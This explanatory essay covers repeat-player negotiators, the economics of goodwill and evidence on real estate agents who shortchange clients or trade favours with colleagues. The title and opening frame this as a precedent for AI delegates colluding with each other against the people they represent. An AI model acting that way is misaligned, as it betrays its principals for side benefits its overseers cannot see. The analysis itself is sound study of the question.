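# Repeat-player lawyers, real estate brokers and courtroom workgroups as precedents for collusion between AI delegates

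## Principals, delegates and repeat players

People often bargain through somebody else. A home seller hires a real estate agent, an injured driver hires a lawyer, and a criminal defendant has a defence lawyer to deal with the prosecutor. The hired negotiator knows the trade and very often knows the negotiator on the other side. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, raises the possibility that AI agents will also bargain for humans and with each other.

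Ann is selling a house to Bill, and each has hired a negotiator. Ann and Bill will probably never deal with each other again, but their negotiators work the same few neighbourhoods and will face each other over another house next month, and several more times before the year is out. Ann's negotiator thinks that Bill could go $10,000 higher, but that getting him there would take an unpleasant week. If she doesn't push him, Ann will see the same price whether her negotiator wanted the week off, wanted an easy time from Bill's negotiator next month, followed a local custom of not pushing so late in a sale, or judged that the deal would collapse and leave Ann worse off.

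A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf someone else acts. Ann and Bill are principals, and the negotiators are their delegates. A delegate can be a human or an AI system. Economists would call a delegate an "agent", but that word also refers to real estate agents and AI agents.

A delegate's marginal stake is the share of each extra dollar won for the principal that the delegate keeps. It differs from the size of the fee. A lawyer who bills by the hour may earn a great deal from a case and still have a marginal stake of zero, because winning another $10,000 for the client adds nothing to the bill. A lawyer who takes 40% of whatever the client recovers has a marginal stake of 40%. A typical American real estate agent has a marginal stake of about 1.5%, so an extra $10,000 for the client would earn the agent $150.

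A principal can sometimes benefit when a delegate's incentives differ from their own. Hadfield and Koh cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that a principal can gain by sending a negotiator who wants the deal less than the principal does. They add that people could in theory choose an AI delegate's preferences far more freely than a human's. An AI delegate earns no commission, but its behaviour depends on how its designer trained it, and Hadfield and Koh compare the designer's specification of a reward to a contract that cannot cover every case. The principal in that comparison is the designer, who will usually not be the person the system bargains for.

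### Galanter's repeat player

The American legal scholar Marc Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), asked what happens to a legal system when some parties use the courts all the time and others hardly ever do. He called the regular users repeat players and the occasional ones one-shotters. Insurance companies, prosecutors and finance companies are repeat players. A spouse in a divorce, a car-accident victim and a person accused of a crime are one-shotters. He meant the two terms as the ends of a scale, with the professional criminal, for example, in between. His ideal type of repeat player has litigated before and expects to again, has little at stake in any one case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests.

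A repeat player has advantages unrelated to the merits of a case. It gets to know the court clerks, and it has a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes its threats believable. It can also accept a loss in one case if that improves its results in later cases. Galanter saw one advantage for one-shotters. A one-shotter who has the means to hurt an opponent can fight as hard as he likes, because the opponent won't have a later case in which to retaliate.

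A year later, Galanter's *Afterword* (1975) collected the figures he could find. In the civil courts of three large American cities, organisations that sued individuals won completely in 65% of cases, while individuals who sued organisations did so in 20%. Organisations also brought far more of these suits. Galanter admitted that the data did not directly tie this pattern to the advantages of repeat play. His original essay was openly speculative, and its explanation of why some parties win remains a set of plausible conjectures, although *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer, 1999) described the essay as perhaps the most influential article in its field.

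His treatment of two repeat players who face each other matters more for Ann. He expected them to litigate little, because each can punish the other by withdrawing from dealings that benefit both, and he thought studies of businesses and labour relations supported this. The threat only works if the two have continuing dealings, so it would not restrain two insurers that clash once and then go their separate ways.

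When a company restrains itself in this way, it takes both the loss and the benefit. Galanter pointed out that lawyers are repeat players too. A lawyer who holds back to keep an opponent friendly sacrifices the client's interests for a relationship that the client will never use. He wrote that for lawyers who serve a stream of one-shotters, the permanent "client" is the court, the opposing party, or whoever supplies the cases.

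### Four explanations for one soft bargain

One-sided self-dealing occurs when a delegate serves its own interest against its principal's, without any help from the delegate on the other side. Ann's negotiator does this if she gives up because avoiding a week of haggling is worth more to her than $150. A large marginal stake does not always prevent this. Suppose a lawyer on a 40% fee could win the client another $10,000, but only through preparation that costs the lawyer $5,000. The lawyer's share would be $4,000, so the lawyer settles, even though the extra work would have left lawyer and client $5,000 better off in total. Galanter cites a finding that personal injury lawyers lost money on all but the largest claims if they prepared thoroughly and did not settle early.

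Delegates of different principals collude when they favour each other, now or over time, in a way that harms at least one of their own principals. They can do this without discussing it, if Ann's negotiator expects something in return for holding back and Bill's negotiator tends to give it.

Through shared habit, people who do the same work in the same place come to treat a certain price, sentence or settlement as normal, or the "going rate", for a type of case. Galanter had heard that settlements of car-injury claims worked almost like precedents among the lawyers who handled them. A lawyer who asks for the going rate may well cost an unusual client money, but this isn't a favour to anyone, so nobody owes the lawyer anything in return.

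Cooperation between opposing lawyers can also benefit both clients. Two lawyers who trust each other can exchange documents without fighting over them, and Gilson and Mnookin's *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) argues that clients can gain by picking lawyers known for cooperating.

Each explanation predicts something different when circumstances change.

| | If the delegates will not meet again | If the delegate's marginal stake rises | Effect on the clients |
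|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided self-dealing | No change | It shrinks | The delegate's own client loses |
| Collusion between delegates | It fades | It shrinks | At least one client loses |
| Shared habit | No change | Little change | Either client may lose, or neither |
| Cooperation that benefits both clients | It fades | Hard to predict | Both gain, after fees |

Collusion between delegates is hard to distinguish from cooperation that helps their clients, because both depend on the delegates expecting to meet again. Negotiators who know each other and bargain more gently could be doing either. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how the clients on both sides fared, after fees, compared with clients whose delegates were strangers. Those data are much harder to get than data on how often two lawyers have met.

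Strangers can also be hard to find because, as Galanter remarked, repeat players tend to belong to networks in which news about behaviour travels quickly and easily. If Ann's negotiator is rough with a newcomer, the negotiator's regular counterparts may soon hear about it, so her treatment of the newcomer does not show how she behaves without a relationship to protect. A delegate who is about to retire is a better test. She has no future favours to collect, so collusion should weaken in her last few deals, whereas a habit of asking the going rate would continue. The test is imperfect because a negotiator who is about to leave may also put in less work.

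### When going easy pays

A simple model shows what the motive to collude depends on. Ann's negotiator can press or go easy. Pressing wins Ann an extra amount G, and her negotiator keeps a share s of it, so the negotiator earns sG today. But the negotiator also loses the goodwill of Bill's negotiator, who might otherwise return calls promptly, be flexible about dates, or pass on a tip about a house coming up for sale. Let this goodwill be worth V to Ann's negotiator at each later meeting.

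A benefit at the next meeting counts for less than the same benefit today. Multiply it by d, a number between 0 and 1 that covers both her impatience and the chance that the next meeting never takes place. For the meeting after that, multiply by d twice, and so on. The goodwill she would lose by pressing is therefore worth

dV + d²V + d³V + … = dV/(1 − d)

and she goes easy when

sG < dV/(1 − d).

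Suppose G is $10,000, s is 2%, V is $50 and d is 0.9. Pressing earns Ann's negotiator 2% of $10,000, or $200, while the goodwill from going easy is worth 0.9 × $50 / 0.1, or $450. The negotiator therefore goes easy, which leaves her $250 better off but costs Ann the $9,800 she would have kept of the extra money.

If s rises to 10% and nothing else changes, pressing earns the negotiator $1,000, more than the $450 the goodwill is worth to her, so she presses and Ann keeps an extra $9,000. She also presses if s stays at 2% but d falls to 0.5, as it might if the negotiators seldom meet or one of them may soon leave the business. The goodwill is then worth 0.5 × $50 / 0.5, or $50, less than the $200 from pressing. With the other numbers at their starting values, she presses once the marginal stake exceeds 4.5%, or once d falls below 0.8.

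Goodwill worth only $50 a meeting, perhaps half an hour of a professional's time, outweighs $10,000 of the client's money because the negotiator receives so little of the $10,000.

The model leaves out Ann's power to reward or punish. If she would recommend a negotiator who got her a good price, and her recommendations were worth $300 to the negotiator, pressing would bring in $500 and the negotiator would press. This only works if Ann can recognise a good price and knows people who are about to sell. Galanter quotes a study of solo lawyers that found a client unlikely to return, or to send others, mattered less to them than whoever had supplied the case. The model also assumes that Bill's negotiator notices when someone presses him, remembers it, and never forgives. If he forgot or forgave sooner, going easy on him would be worth less.

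The form the goodwill takes also matters. Suppose the only favour on offer is a matching concession, so that Ann's negotiator gives away $10,000 of her client's money today and Bill's negotiator gives away $10,000 of his client's money next time. At a 2% stake, she loses by the trade, because she gives up $200 now for $200 at the next meeting, which is worth only $180 to her today. Delegates with equal stakes therefore gain nothing by swapping equal sums of their clients' money. For collusion to benefit them, the favour has to be worth more to the delegate who receives it than to the one who grants it (a win in a case that the recipient badly needs to win, for example), or it has to reach the delegate without passing through the client's account, as saved hours and referrals do. Anyone checking for collusion should examine those benefits as well as prices.

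Critics of American mass litigation have made the same comparison in words. *It's Good to Have the "Haves" on Your Side* (Bradt and Rave, 2019) summarises their charge that a lawyer who hopes for a leading post in later suits may gain more from good relations with other regulars than from getting the most for present clients. Bradt and Rave accept that the risk is real but think the critics may overstate it. In their example, one plaintiffs' lawyer backs another for a post in one suit and receives the same support in the next. Those two lawyers are on the same side, so the goodwill in V can come from allies as well as opponents.

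### Transfers and joint losses

If Ann's negotiator doesn't push hard and the house sells for $10,000 less, Bill pays $10,000 less. This transfers money from Ann to Bill but leaves their combined wealth unchanged. Ann has reason to be angry, since she paid for an advocate and did not get one. But a researcher who looks only at sale prices and finds that sellers get less cannot conclude that clients as a group are poorer, particularly as many sellers go on to buy another house.

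A joint loss leaves both principals worse off, whereas a transfer benefits one at the other's expense. A worked example from Gilson and Mnookin shows the difference. Able and Baker are in a dispute over $100. Each can hand over all the relevant information or hide the unfavourable part, and if one hides it, the other must spend $15 to uncover some of it. If both are open, the judge gives each $50. If only Able hides information, the judge moves $20 from Baker to Able and Baker spends $15, so Able ends up with $70 and Baker with $15. If both hide information, the judge still splits the money evenly, but each has spent $15 and ends up with $35, so they lose $30 between them without any transfer from one to the other.

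Each side still does better by hiding, whatever the other does ($70 beats $50, and $35 beats $15), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If lawyers do the digging and the $15 is each lawyer's fee, the $30 that the clients lose is the lawyers' income. Gilson and Mnookin warn that lawyers may "collude" to make a conflict worse when that suits them. Two lawyers who fight over every document for a year may therefore be colluding, since the fight earns both of them fees.

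Fees are the most obvious source of joint loss, but a poor match between buyer and house is another. If Bill's negotiator shows him only houses listed by friendly colleagues, Bill may buy one that suits him less well, and the owner of a better house loses a buyer. In a criminal case, a defendant who pleads guilty on weak evidence gives up the chance of an acquittal at trial, and the public, whom the prosecutor represents, may see the wrong person convicted.

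Negotiators can also trade favours across deals. Suppose Ann's negotiator gives way to Bill's this month, and Bill's negotiator returns the favour next month, when both represent different clients. If each concession is worth $10,000, two of the four clients lose that amount and two gain it. The total is unchanged, but each negotiator has sold out a client. The gains and losses might even out for a client who dealt often enough, but a one-shotter has only one deal. Galanter noted that the legal profession treats such trades very differently depending on who the clients are. A lawyer for an insurance company may give up some cases to gain on others, because the same company bears all the results. If an injury lawyer did that with a series of separate clients, the profession would consider it unethical.

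## Real estate agents selling their own homes and their clients' homes

Real estate agents sometimes sell their own homes, in which case they keep nearly all of any extra dollar from the sale. Few other hired experts do the same job for themselves that they do for clients, so these sales offer a rare comparison. If agents get more for their own homes than for similar homes that belong to clients, the clients may be getting poor service. In *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (2005, published in a journal in 2008), Levitt and Syverson made this comparison using home sales in the Chicago suburbs. *Freakonomics*, by Levitt and Stephen Dubner, made the result widely known, and trade articles such as HousingWire's *Why real estate agents are listing their own homes* repeat it.

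### The price of another week

In the sales that Levitt and Syverson describe, the seller usually pays a commission of 6% of the price, split equally between the seller's agent and the buyer's agent. The seller's agent passes about half of her 3% to her firm, which leaves her with about 1.5% of the price. She also bears much of the expense and work of selling, including advertising, showings and open houses. If her expenses and time come to $200 a week, she gains from another week on the market only if it raises the price by more than $200 / 0.015, or about $13,333.

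Suppose Ann has an offer of $300,000, and her agent knows that somebody will offer $313,333 next week. Ann would want to wait, because she would get about $12,500 more after commission. Her agent would not care whether she waited. If next week's offer were $310,000, the agent would prefer Ann to sell today. Levitt and Syverson point out that sharecroppers typically keep half of what they grow, and some economists think even that share distorts how they farm.

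Ann makes the final decision, and she may well know that her agent likes quick sales. Levitt and Syverson argue that she will often follow the agent's advice anyway. If an offer is so low that even the agent would rather wait, Ann should certainly refuse it, so the advice is still useful to her. But she can't learn much more from it than "accept" or "refuse", because the agent has a reason to describe every offer she wants accepted as excellent.

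Agents' own homes should therefore stay on the market longer and sell for more than identical homes owned by clients. Both differences should be larger where the agent knows much more than the client.

### 98,000 sales near Chicago

Levitt and Syverson used data from the local Multiple Listing Service, the shared database in which agents advertise homes to one another. The data covered 98,038 sales of single-family homes in 34 suburbs between 1992 and 2002. The seller was a real estate agent in 3,330 of these sales. They left out homes that sold twice within three years because the first buyer had probably planned to renovate and resell.

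Agents' homes sold for $48,445 more on average than other homes on the same block. But they were also larger and newer, and had more fireplaces and master bathrooms. When Levitt and Syverson controlled for the size of the home and the city and year of the sale, the difference fell to 4.8%. It fell to 4.2% when they added features such as the home's age, style and air conditioning, and to 3.8% when they added words from the written listing. Finally, they compared homes on the same block and estimated that agents' homes sold for 3.7% more and took 9.5 days longer to sell.

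The median home sold for $208,000, and 3.7% of that is about $7,700. An agent who held out for that money on a client's behalf would collect about $115 of it, but waiting 9.5 days at $200 a week would cost her about $270. If the home were her own, she would still bear the $270 cost but would keep most of the $7,700.

To test whether the agent's knowledge mattered, Levitt and Syverson sorted blocks by how much house styles varied. An owner on a street of near-identical houses can work out what hers is worth from the neighbours' sales. Agents' homes sold for 4.3% more than clients' homes on the most varied third of blocks, 3.9% more on the middle third and 2.3% more on the most uniform third. On the most uniform third, there was also no clear difference in the time to sell.

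Agents' own homes that came on the market in 1992–95 sold for 4.9% more than clients' homes and took about 15 days longer to sell. By 2000–02, when sellers could look up recent prices on the internet, the differences were 2.9% and two and a half days. Judging by the paper's standard errors, chance alone would not easily produce either the contrast between blocks or the fall over time, though the fall is less certain.

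### Better houses, more work or more patience

Levitt and Syverson reject the explanations that agents own better houses in ways the database does not record, or that they work harder when the house is their own. An attractive or well-marketed house should sell sooner, but agents' homes sold later.

Patience alone probably doesn't explain why agents wait longer and get higher prices when they sell their own homes. A client who gives up 3.7% of the price to sell 9.5 days earlier is in effect paying annual interest of about 140%. Even if the delay costs an owner 20% a year, which is a high rate, agents still come out 3.2% ahead. Levitt and Syverson also see no reason for agents to be less afraid of risk than other sellers, since an agent's income already depends on the local housing market. Neither patience nor a tolerance for risk would explain why the premium was larger on blocks with more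 varied houses.

They then allowed for lasting differences between agents, in case those who sold their own homes were unusually good at selling. The premium fell to 2.9% and the extra time on the market to six and a half days.

The case against patience is strong, but the argument from speed is weaker, because in Levitt and Syverson's estimates some expensive features go with both a higher price and a longer wait. Homes whose listings mentioned granite sold for about 9% more and took 12 days longer, other things equal, and listings for agents' own homes mentioned granite more often than their neighbours' listings did. Levitt and Syverson controlled for granite, but a similar feature missing from the listings would produce the same pattern as bad advice. Not all good qualities go with a longer wait, since homes described as "immaculate" sold faster. Hidden quality could also explain part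 of the contrast between blocks, because a database misses more about a house on a street where every house is different.

### A thousand words instead of sixty-one

A database can miss important differences between houses. *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?* (Liu, Nowak and Smith, 2018), which examined about 275,000 sales in Phoenix and 106,000 in Atlanta, gives the example of two Phoenix houses that sold within two weeks of each other in the same small area. Both had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and about 1,500 square feet, but one sold for $167,000 and the other for $139,900. The listing for the more expensive house mentioned "fully-remodeled baths", while the cheaper one needed "cosmetic work".

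They began with the 2,000 most common words in the listings and used a statistical procedure to pick out those that helped predict the price. They then ran it again to pick out the words that helped predict whether the seller was an agent, and kept every word chosen in either run, more than 1,000 in each city. The second run matters because a word may do little to predict price and still be much more common in agents' listings. Several phrases containing "new" fit this pattern, which suggests that agents make modest improvements before selling their own homes.

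Levitt and Syverson used a list of 61 words and phrases, including "beautiful" and "amazing". Liu and colleagues tried that list as well as their own. The Phoenix and Atlanta figures are for occupied homes.

| Agents' premium | No listing words | The 61-item list | More than 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago suburbs | 4.2% | 3.8% | Not estimated |
| Phoenix | 4.0% | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| Atlanta | 3.3% | 2.1% (not significant) | 1.2% (not significant) |

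When they shuffled the listings at random among the houses, the premium returned to its old level, so the number of words alone had not reduced it. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), concludes that the premiums "dissipate" and that earlier researchers had mistaken missing information about the houses for a distortion in the market.

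The Chicago premium might not shrink as much. Levitt and Syverson had already controlled for fireplaces, air conditioning, building style and exterior material before they added words from the listings. The Phoenix and Atlanta estimates controlled for little beyond age, size, rooms and location, so the words could account for more.

The 2018 paper says that no agency problem exists, but its figures do not quite support that. The remaining 1.7% premium in Phoenix is statistically significant and comes to about $3,500 on the median home. In Atlanta the margin of error runs from roughly −1% to 3.5%, so the true premium could be zero or close to the Chicago figure.

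It is also debatable whether a researcher should control for everything that the wording of a listing captures. Agents write the listings, and they may take more trouble over their own. Liu and colleagues reply that the most telling words describe things a visitor can check, such as travertine floors. But if an agent replaces her own worktops before selling and never suggests this to a client who would have profited from it, the method counts the client's loss as a difference between the houses. A client who heard the advice and preferred not to spend the money would have no grounds for complaint.

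The results on time to sale are stronger evidence against the Chicago argument. Agents' own homes in Phoenix and Atlanta generally did not take longer to sell, except in Phoenix during the housing bust, and the evidence for that exception is weak. Levitt and Syverson rejected hidden quality and extra effort as explanations mainly because agents' homes took longer to sell, so their main reason does not apply in these cities. The trend in Phoenix also differed from Chicago's. After controlling for the words in the listings, the Phoenix premium rose from 1.0% in 2000–03 to 2.7% in the recovery after the bust, even though sellers could find more information online over that time.

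### Relatives, Singapore and Stanford

Lopez (2021), in *Asymmetric information and personal affiliations in brokered housing transactions*, found that sellers with a real estate licence got about 1.6% more, or $3,200. Sellers with a licensed spouse, sibling or parent got about the same premium. This is consistent with ordinary clients lacking candid advice, though licensed relatives might also pass on renovation tips. The premium was larger where appraisal training gave sellers better knowledge of values, and smaller where public property records were informative. Lopez also found signs that agents and their relatives timed the market, and gains from good timing need not come at a client's expense.

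Evidence from Singapore is mainly about agents as buyers. Agarwal, He and colleagues (2019), in *Do real estate agents have information advantages in housing markets?*, matched the names of registered agents to 108,534 purchases of private flats between 1995 and 2012. Agents made 5,775 of the purchases and paid 2.54% less than other buyers of comparable flats. When the researchers compared sales of the same flat to an agent and to another buyer, the discount was about 1.5%. Most of the discount seems to come from bargaining. Agents chose flats with asking prices about 0.5% lower, then negotiated the price down by 1.8% more than other buyers did.

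Agents' buying discount shows that they know things that are worth money, but it is poor evidence that they fail their clients. Buyers in Singapore do not have to hire an agent, so the comparison is with other buyers in general, whether or not an agent represented them. Agarwal and colleagues report in a footnote that they did not find higher prices when agents sold their own homes. The buying discount fell from about 2.7% to 0.9% after a new regulator began work in 2010 and banned agents from representing both sides of a sale, but with only two years of later data, that fall could be chance.

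On the Stanford University campus, sellers can advertise for free through the university's housing office, so a seller who hires an agent is paying for the agent's other services. In *Do Sellers' Brokers Raise or Reduce Home Prices?*, Bernheim and Meer (2010) studied 755 sales there, 133 of them with an agent, and estimated that using an agent lowered the price by 5.9% to 7.7%. The market is small and unusual because only faculty and some senior staff can buy. Still, the sellers were well educated and had good information, which should have made them harder to mislead. After an early draft circulated among the homeowners, the share of sellers who used an agent fell from 59.5% in 2006 to 28.6% in 2007.

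Amornsiripanitch, Strahan and Zhang (2025), in *Aging and Housing Returns*, found that older sellers earn lower returns on their homes. Poor upkeep explains part of the gap, but older people also sell more often to investors and through private listings outside the shared database. The gap narrowed after reforms made private listings more transparent. The researchers suggest that agents who gain more from selling many homes than from getting high prices may particularly harm older clients.

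### Raising the agent's stake

If the problem is that agents keep too little of each extra dollar in the sale price, a larger share should help, but a modest increase would not do much. At the RE/MAX brokerage, agents pay the firm a fixed fee and keep the whole 3% commission. If another week of selling costs such an agent $200, the price would still have to rise by $6,667 to make that week worthwhile. Levitt and Syverson mention a small study by Munneke and Yavas that found no difference between RE/MAX agents and others in price or time to sell.

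An agent who bought the house outright and resold it would keep all the gain from a higher price. But she would pay $1,000 to $1,500 a month in interest on a $200,000 home while it stood empty. Levitt and Syverson think this arrangement could easily cost more than the agent's weak incentives do, especially as a low price only transfers money from seller to buyer. A commission that rises steeply above a target price would be cheaper, but the seller would need to know the right target, and sellers hire agents partly because they don't. Levitt and Syverson find it puzzling that so few sellers pay an independent appraiser to tell them.

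### The agent on the other side

How much clients lose through their agents' advice is still in dispute. Even if the Chicago estimate is right, self-dealing by one agent is enough to explain the loss, since Ann's agent can save herself a week's work without Bill's agent knowing.

Comparing agents' sales of their own homes with their sales of clients' homes cannot by itself rule out collusion. Agents selling their own homes keep close to 100% of any increase in the price, which would also discourage them from doing favours for people they regularly deal with.

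Some buyers in the Chicago data had no agent of their own. Levitt and Syverson found that clients' homes sold for practically the same price whether or not the buyer had an agent. This suggests that sellers' agents were not giving way to buyers' agents, since clients would then have got less when the buyer had one. The premium on agents' own homes was 5.2% when the buyer had no agent and 3.3% when the buyer had one. Levitt and Syverson think that agents bargain hard with buyers who have no agent when selling their own homes, but avoid risking the deal when selling for a client, because without a buyer's agent they collect both halves of the commission.

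That double commission also weakens the clue, because it gives the seller's agent a selfish reason to bargain less hard when there is no other agent to favour. This could hide any favours in sales with two agents. A better test would use the names of the agents on both sides and how often they had dealt with each other before.

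## Real estate agents who deal with each other repeatedly

The shared databases that agents use to advertise homes often record who acted on each side of a sale. Researchers can use them to count how many sales two agents had previously closed together and check whether their clients got unusual prices. Home sales are probably the best place to look for collusion between human delegates, because there are so many of them and the prices are on record. Studies so far have reached conflicting results.

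### Agents who have worked together before

Smith, Zahirovic-Herbert and Gibler (2019), in *Building Social Capital at the Expense of Principals*, found that a single-family house sells for less when the two agents have worked together before. The effect persisted as the market rose and fell. They argue that an agent earns her living from many sales with the same colleagues, so she may do better by building a network of cooperative agents than by pushing for the best price in any one sale.

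It isn't obvious why the price should fall, because both agents earn a percentage of it. If Ann's agent and Bill's agent wanted to profit at their clients' expense, they would do slightly better by persuading Bill to pay more. One possible reason is that sellers are easier to pressure. A seller normally signs a contract giving one agent the exclusive right to sell the home. Kryzanowski, Wu and Zhou (2021), in *Conflicts of Interest and Agent Heterogeneity in Buyer Brokerage*, list Quebec, California and Texas among the places where buyers did not have to sign anything similar. Bill could leave an agent who urged him to overpay, and that agent would earn nothing, but Ann has to stay with hers until the contract expires.

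Agents also benefit from an easy negotiation. *The Effect of Friendship on Decisions*, an early working paper on relationships between agents, points out that clients remember how the bargaining went as well as the price. They are more likely to recommend an agent after a smooth sale, and may not hire her again after a rough one. An agent can please both her client and her colleague by bargaining gently, because the client cannot know what a harder bargain would have brought.

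The simplest favour one agent could do another would be to reveal the lowest price a seller would accept. Suppose Ann advertises her house at $300,000 but would accept $291,000. If her agent tells Bill's agent this, Ann may lose $9,000, while her agent loses $135 in commission. In a survey covered by the trade publication Inman (2011), 14% of respondents thought that listing agents commonly told buyers' agents this price. Another 37% thought it was infrequent and 39% thought it was rare. These are impressions of other people's conduct, and anyone who reveals a client's lowest price has good reason to hide it.

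Prices can be lower between agents who know each other for reasons other than traded favours. Agents who meet often tend to work in the same few neighbourhoods, and the houses there may be in worse condition than the database shows. Busy agents, who meet the same colleagues more often than other agents do, may also prefer quick sales at lower prices, whoever is on the other side.

### Favours when an agent sells her own home

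Lin, Liu and Xie (2024), in *Market distortions with collusion of agents*, connect collusion with the premium on agents' own homes. They presented an earlier version in 2019 at the *Agency Problems* conference session of the American Real Estate and Urban Economics Association, where they reported that collusion increases both this premium and the discount on clients' homes.

Agents who deal with each other repeatedly may have more reason to trade favours when one of them is selling her own house. Two agents who each earn a 1.5% commission gain nothing by swapping equal sums of their clients' money. But an agent who sells her own house keeps nearly all of any increase in the price. If Bill's agent persuades Bill to pay her $10,000 too much, the seller gains almost $10,000 and Bill's agent earns another $150 in commission. She can repay him later by conceding $10,000 of a client's money, which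 costs her only $150.

Such chances are uncommon, since agents were the sellers in only about 3% of the Chicago sales that Levitt and Syverson studied. The premium on those homes was smaller when the buyer had an agent, but it should have been larger if buyers' agents routinely helped colleagues in this way. A few close pairs of agents might still do it without changing the average premium much.

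The weight Lin and colleagues' result deserves depends on how they decided which agents were colluding. Sales records don't list collusion, so researchers need a stand-in. Kryzanowski and colleagues, for example, treat a sale as a "collusion opportunity" if both agents work for the same office or firm. Past sales between the two agents are another possible sign. The 2019 summary doesn't include Lin and colleagues' choice of stand-in or any figures. The keywords of the 2024 article include "propensity score", a method in which researchers estimate how likely each sale was to fall into a certain group, then compare sales inside and outside the group that had similar estimates. This can correct for recorded differences, such as the size of the house, but it can't show that agents who had an opportunity to collude did so.

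### Foreclosed homes in Dallas–Fort Worth

In *Real estate agents’ collaboration and housing outcomes*, Fang, Hayunga and Munneke (2026) studied more than 150,000 sales of single-family homes in the Dallas–Fort Worth area. They distinguished depth, meaning repeated sales between the same two agents, from breadth, meaning how widely an agent collaborates with others. They estimated price and time on the market together because the two affect each other. A cheap house tends to sell fast, and a house that sits unsold tends to get cheaper. They also controlled in detail for the agents’ characteristics.

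In conventional sales, neither depth nor breadth made a material difference to the price or the time on the market after controlling for those characteristics. This is good news for an ordinary seller like Ann. The result is an average, so some pairs of agents could be trading favours while others cooperate in ways that help their clients. But if agents who know each other commonly cost their clients a lot of money, a study of this size should have detected it.

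The results were different for homes that a lender had taken over after the borrower defaulted, known as "real estate owned" (REO) homes. Once two agents had closed two such sales together, further sales between them closed at prices roughly 2–3% lower, while time on the market hardly changed. Fang and colleagues traced the discount to the negotiation, where listing agents became more willing to accept less than the original list price as the relationship deepened.

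On a $300,000 home, a discount of 2–3% costs the seller $6,000 to $9,000 before commission. A listing agent with a marginal stake of 1.5% loses $90 to $135. In the earlier model of goodwill, with d at 0.9, she would accept that loss if her colleague's goodwill were worth more than $10 to $15 to her at each later meeting, and a promptly returned phone call might be worth that much. Even with d at 0.5, goodwill worth $90 to $135 a meeting would cover her loss, and that is still very little compared with the seller's loss.

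Of the findings on pairs of agents, this one most closely resembles collusion. A shared habit of accepting low offers on foreclosed homes would also affect sales between agents who had not dealt with each other before. If the agents' cooperation had helped the lender, the lender should have gotten something in return, most likely a faster sale, but these sales were not noticeably faster.

The discount may also have an innocent explanation. A buyer's agent who repeatedly handles purchases of foreclosed homes may represent an investor who buys many of them. A lender might reasonably accept 2% less from an investor who pays cash and never backs out, even if the sale takes just as long. It would help to know whether the same buyers were behind the repeated sales, and whether the discount disappeared when the same two agents handled a sale to a different buyer.

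The losses fall on lenders even though a bank with hundreds of foreclosed homes is a repeat player in Galanter's sense. The bank could compare its agents' results and drop the ones who give too much away, but the employee who approves an offer may never have seen the house and probably relies on the listing agent to describe its condition and the local market. Ann has lived in her house, talks to her neighbours about what theirs sold for, and may have most of her savings in it. Although she is a one-shotter, she has better information about her sale than the bank has about its own, and a stronger reason to use it.

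### Well-connected agents in Atlanta

Shen and Sun (2025), in *The More, the Merrier*, found that sellers can benefit from an agent with many contacts. They used more than 40,000 sales in Atlanta and measured an agent's connectedness by the number of different agents with whom she had closed deals in the past. An increase of one standard deviation in connectedness went with a 2.61% higher sale price and no extra time on the market. (A standard deviation measures how widely agents vary, so this compares a typical agent with one who is clearly better connected than most.)

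Shen and Sun's abstract gives the gain as about $1,100 on an average home price of $421,000. But a 2.61% gain on $421,000 is about $11,000, so the dollar figure is probably missing a zero.

The researchers think the gain comes from information. Well-connected agents sold unusual houses faster without accepting less for them, and their list prices were closer to the final sale prices. That would make sense if agents with many contacts had a better idea of what a house was worth and who might want it. Finding the right buyer for an unusual house sooner can leave both clients better off. But if the agent just got the same buyer to pay more, the $11,000 would be a transfer from buyer to seller.

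Shen and Sun also found that new connections raised prices more than old ones. A new contact may bring buyers the agent would not otherwise have reached, whereas an exchange of favours takes time to develop.

The main difficulty with this result is that agents who have dealt with many colleagues also tend to be more experienced. An agent who has closed deals with 80 colleagues has sold at least 80 houses, and may get better prices because she is good at her job. Owners of attractive houses may also be more likely to hire her.

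### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. Suppose two agents have each closed 40 sales, one with 40 different colleagues and the other with the same four colleagues ten times each. Shen and Sun's measure would rate the first agent as far better connected, while Smith and colleagues would find most of their repeated pairs among the second agent's sales. A wide network could therefore raise prices even if repeated dealings between the same two agents lower them.

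That can't be the whole explanation, because Fang and colleagues studied both pairs and networks in Dallas–Fort Worth and found that neither mattered in conventional sales. Their controls for agent characteristics may account for this. Skilled and experienced agents know more colleagues, and agents who specialise in one area meet the same colleagues more often. Without full controls for these differences, the effects of skill or specialisation may look like effects of networks or friendships. The cities differ too, so the Dallas result doesn't show that the others are wrong.

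Comparing sales by the same agent would help to show whether agents trade favours. Suppose Ann's agent sells ten similar houses, five to buyers whose agent she has known for years and five to buyers whose agents are strangers. Her skill and her taste for quick sales would be much the same in all ten, so they could not explain lower prices in the first five. If she and the agent she knows sometimes swapped sides, a researcher could also check whether a concession by one led to a concession by the other in a later sale. Returned concessions would be much better evidence of traded favours than a low average price.

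For now, the Dallas–Fort Worth result deserves the most weight for ordinary sales because of its size and controls. Collusion looks more plausible when the seller is an institution that depends on its agent for information about the house.

### One agent for both clients

Dual agency is the extreme case of repeated dealing. When the same agent represents Ann, the seller, and Bill, the buyer, nobody has to remember a favour or trust a colleague to return it. The agent may know the lowest price Ann would accept and the highest Bill would pay. She also collects both halves of the commission, so she has a strong reason to prefer Bill to any buyer with another agent.

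*Brokerage Choice, Dual Agency and Housing Market Strength* (Deng, Seiler and Sun, 2019) models this choice. In the model, the agent picks whichever offer pays her more, and her share of the price depends on whether the buyer comes from inside or outside her firm. If she keeps 3% of an inside offer and 1.5% of an outside one, the outside offer has to be twice as high for her to earn the same amount.

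Two things can narrow the gap. An agent who handles both sides will sometimes take a percentage point off the commission, according to industry sources cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2021). If the buyer's agent is a colleague at the same firm, the seller's agent may receive only a small bonus. The table applies the rule to an inside offer of $300,000, using an invented bonus of 0.1 percentage points and assuming that half of each commission goes to the firm.

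| Who represents the buyer | Share kept by the seller's agent | Her pay on $300,000 | Outside offer that would pay her the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent from another firm | 1.5% | $4,500 | $300,000 |
| A colleague at her firm, with the bonus | 1.6% | $4,800 | $320,000 |
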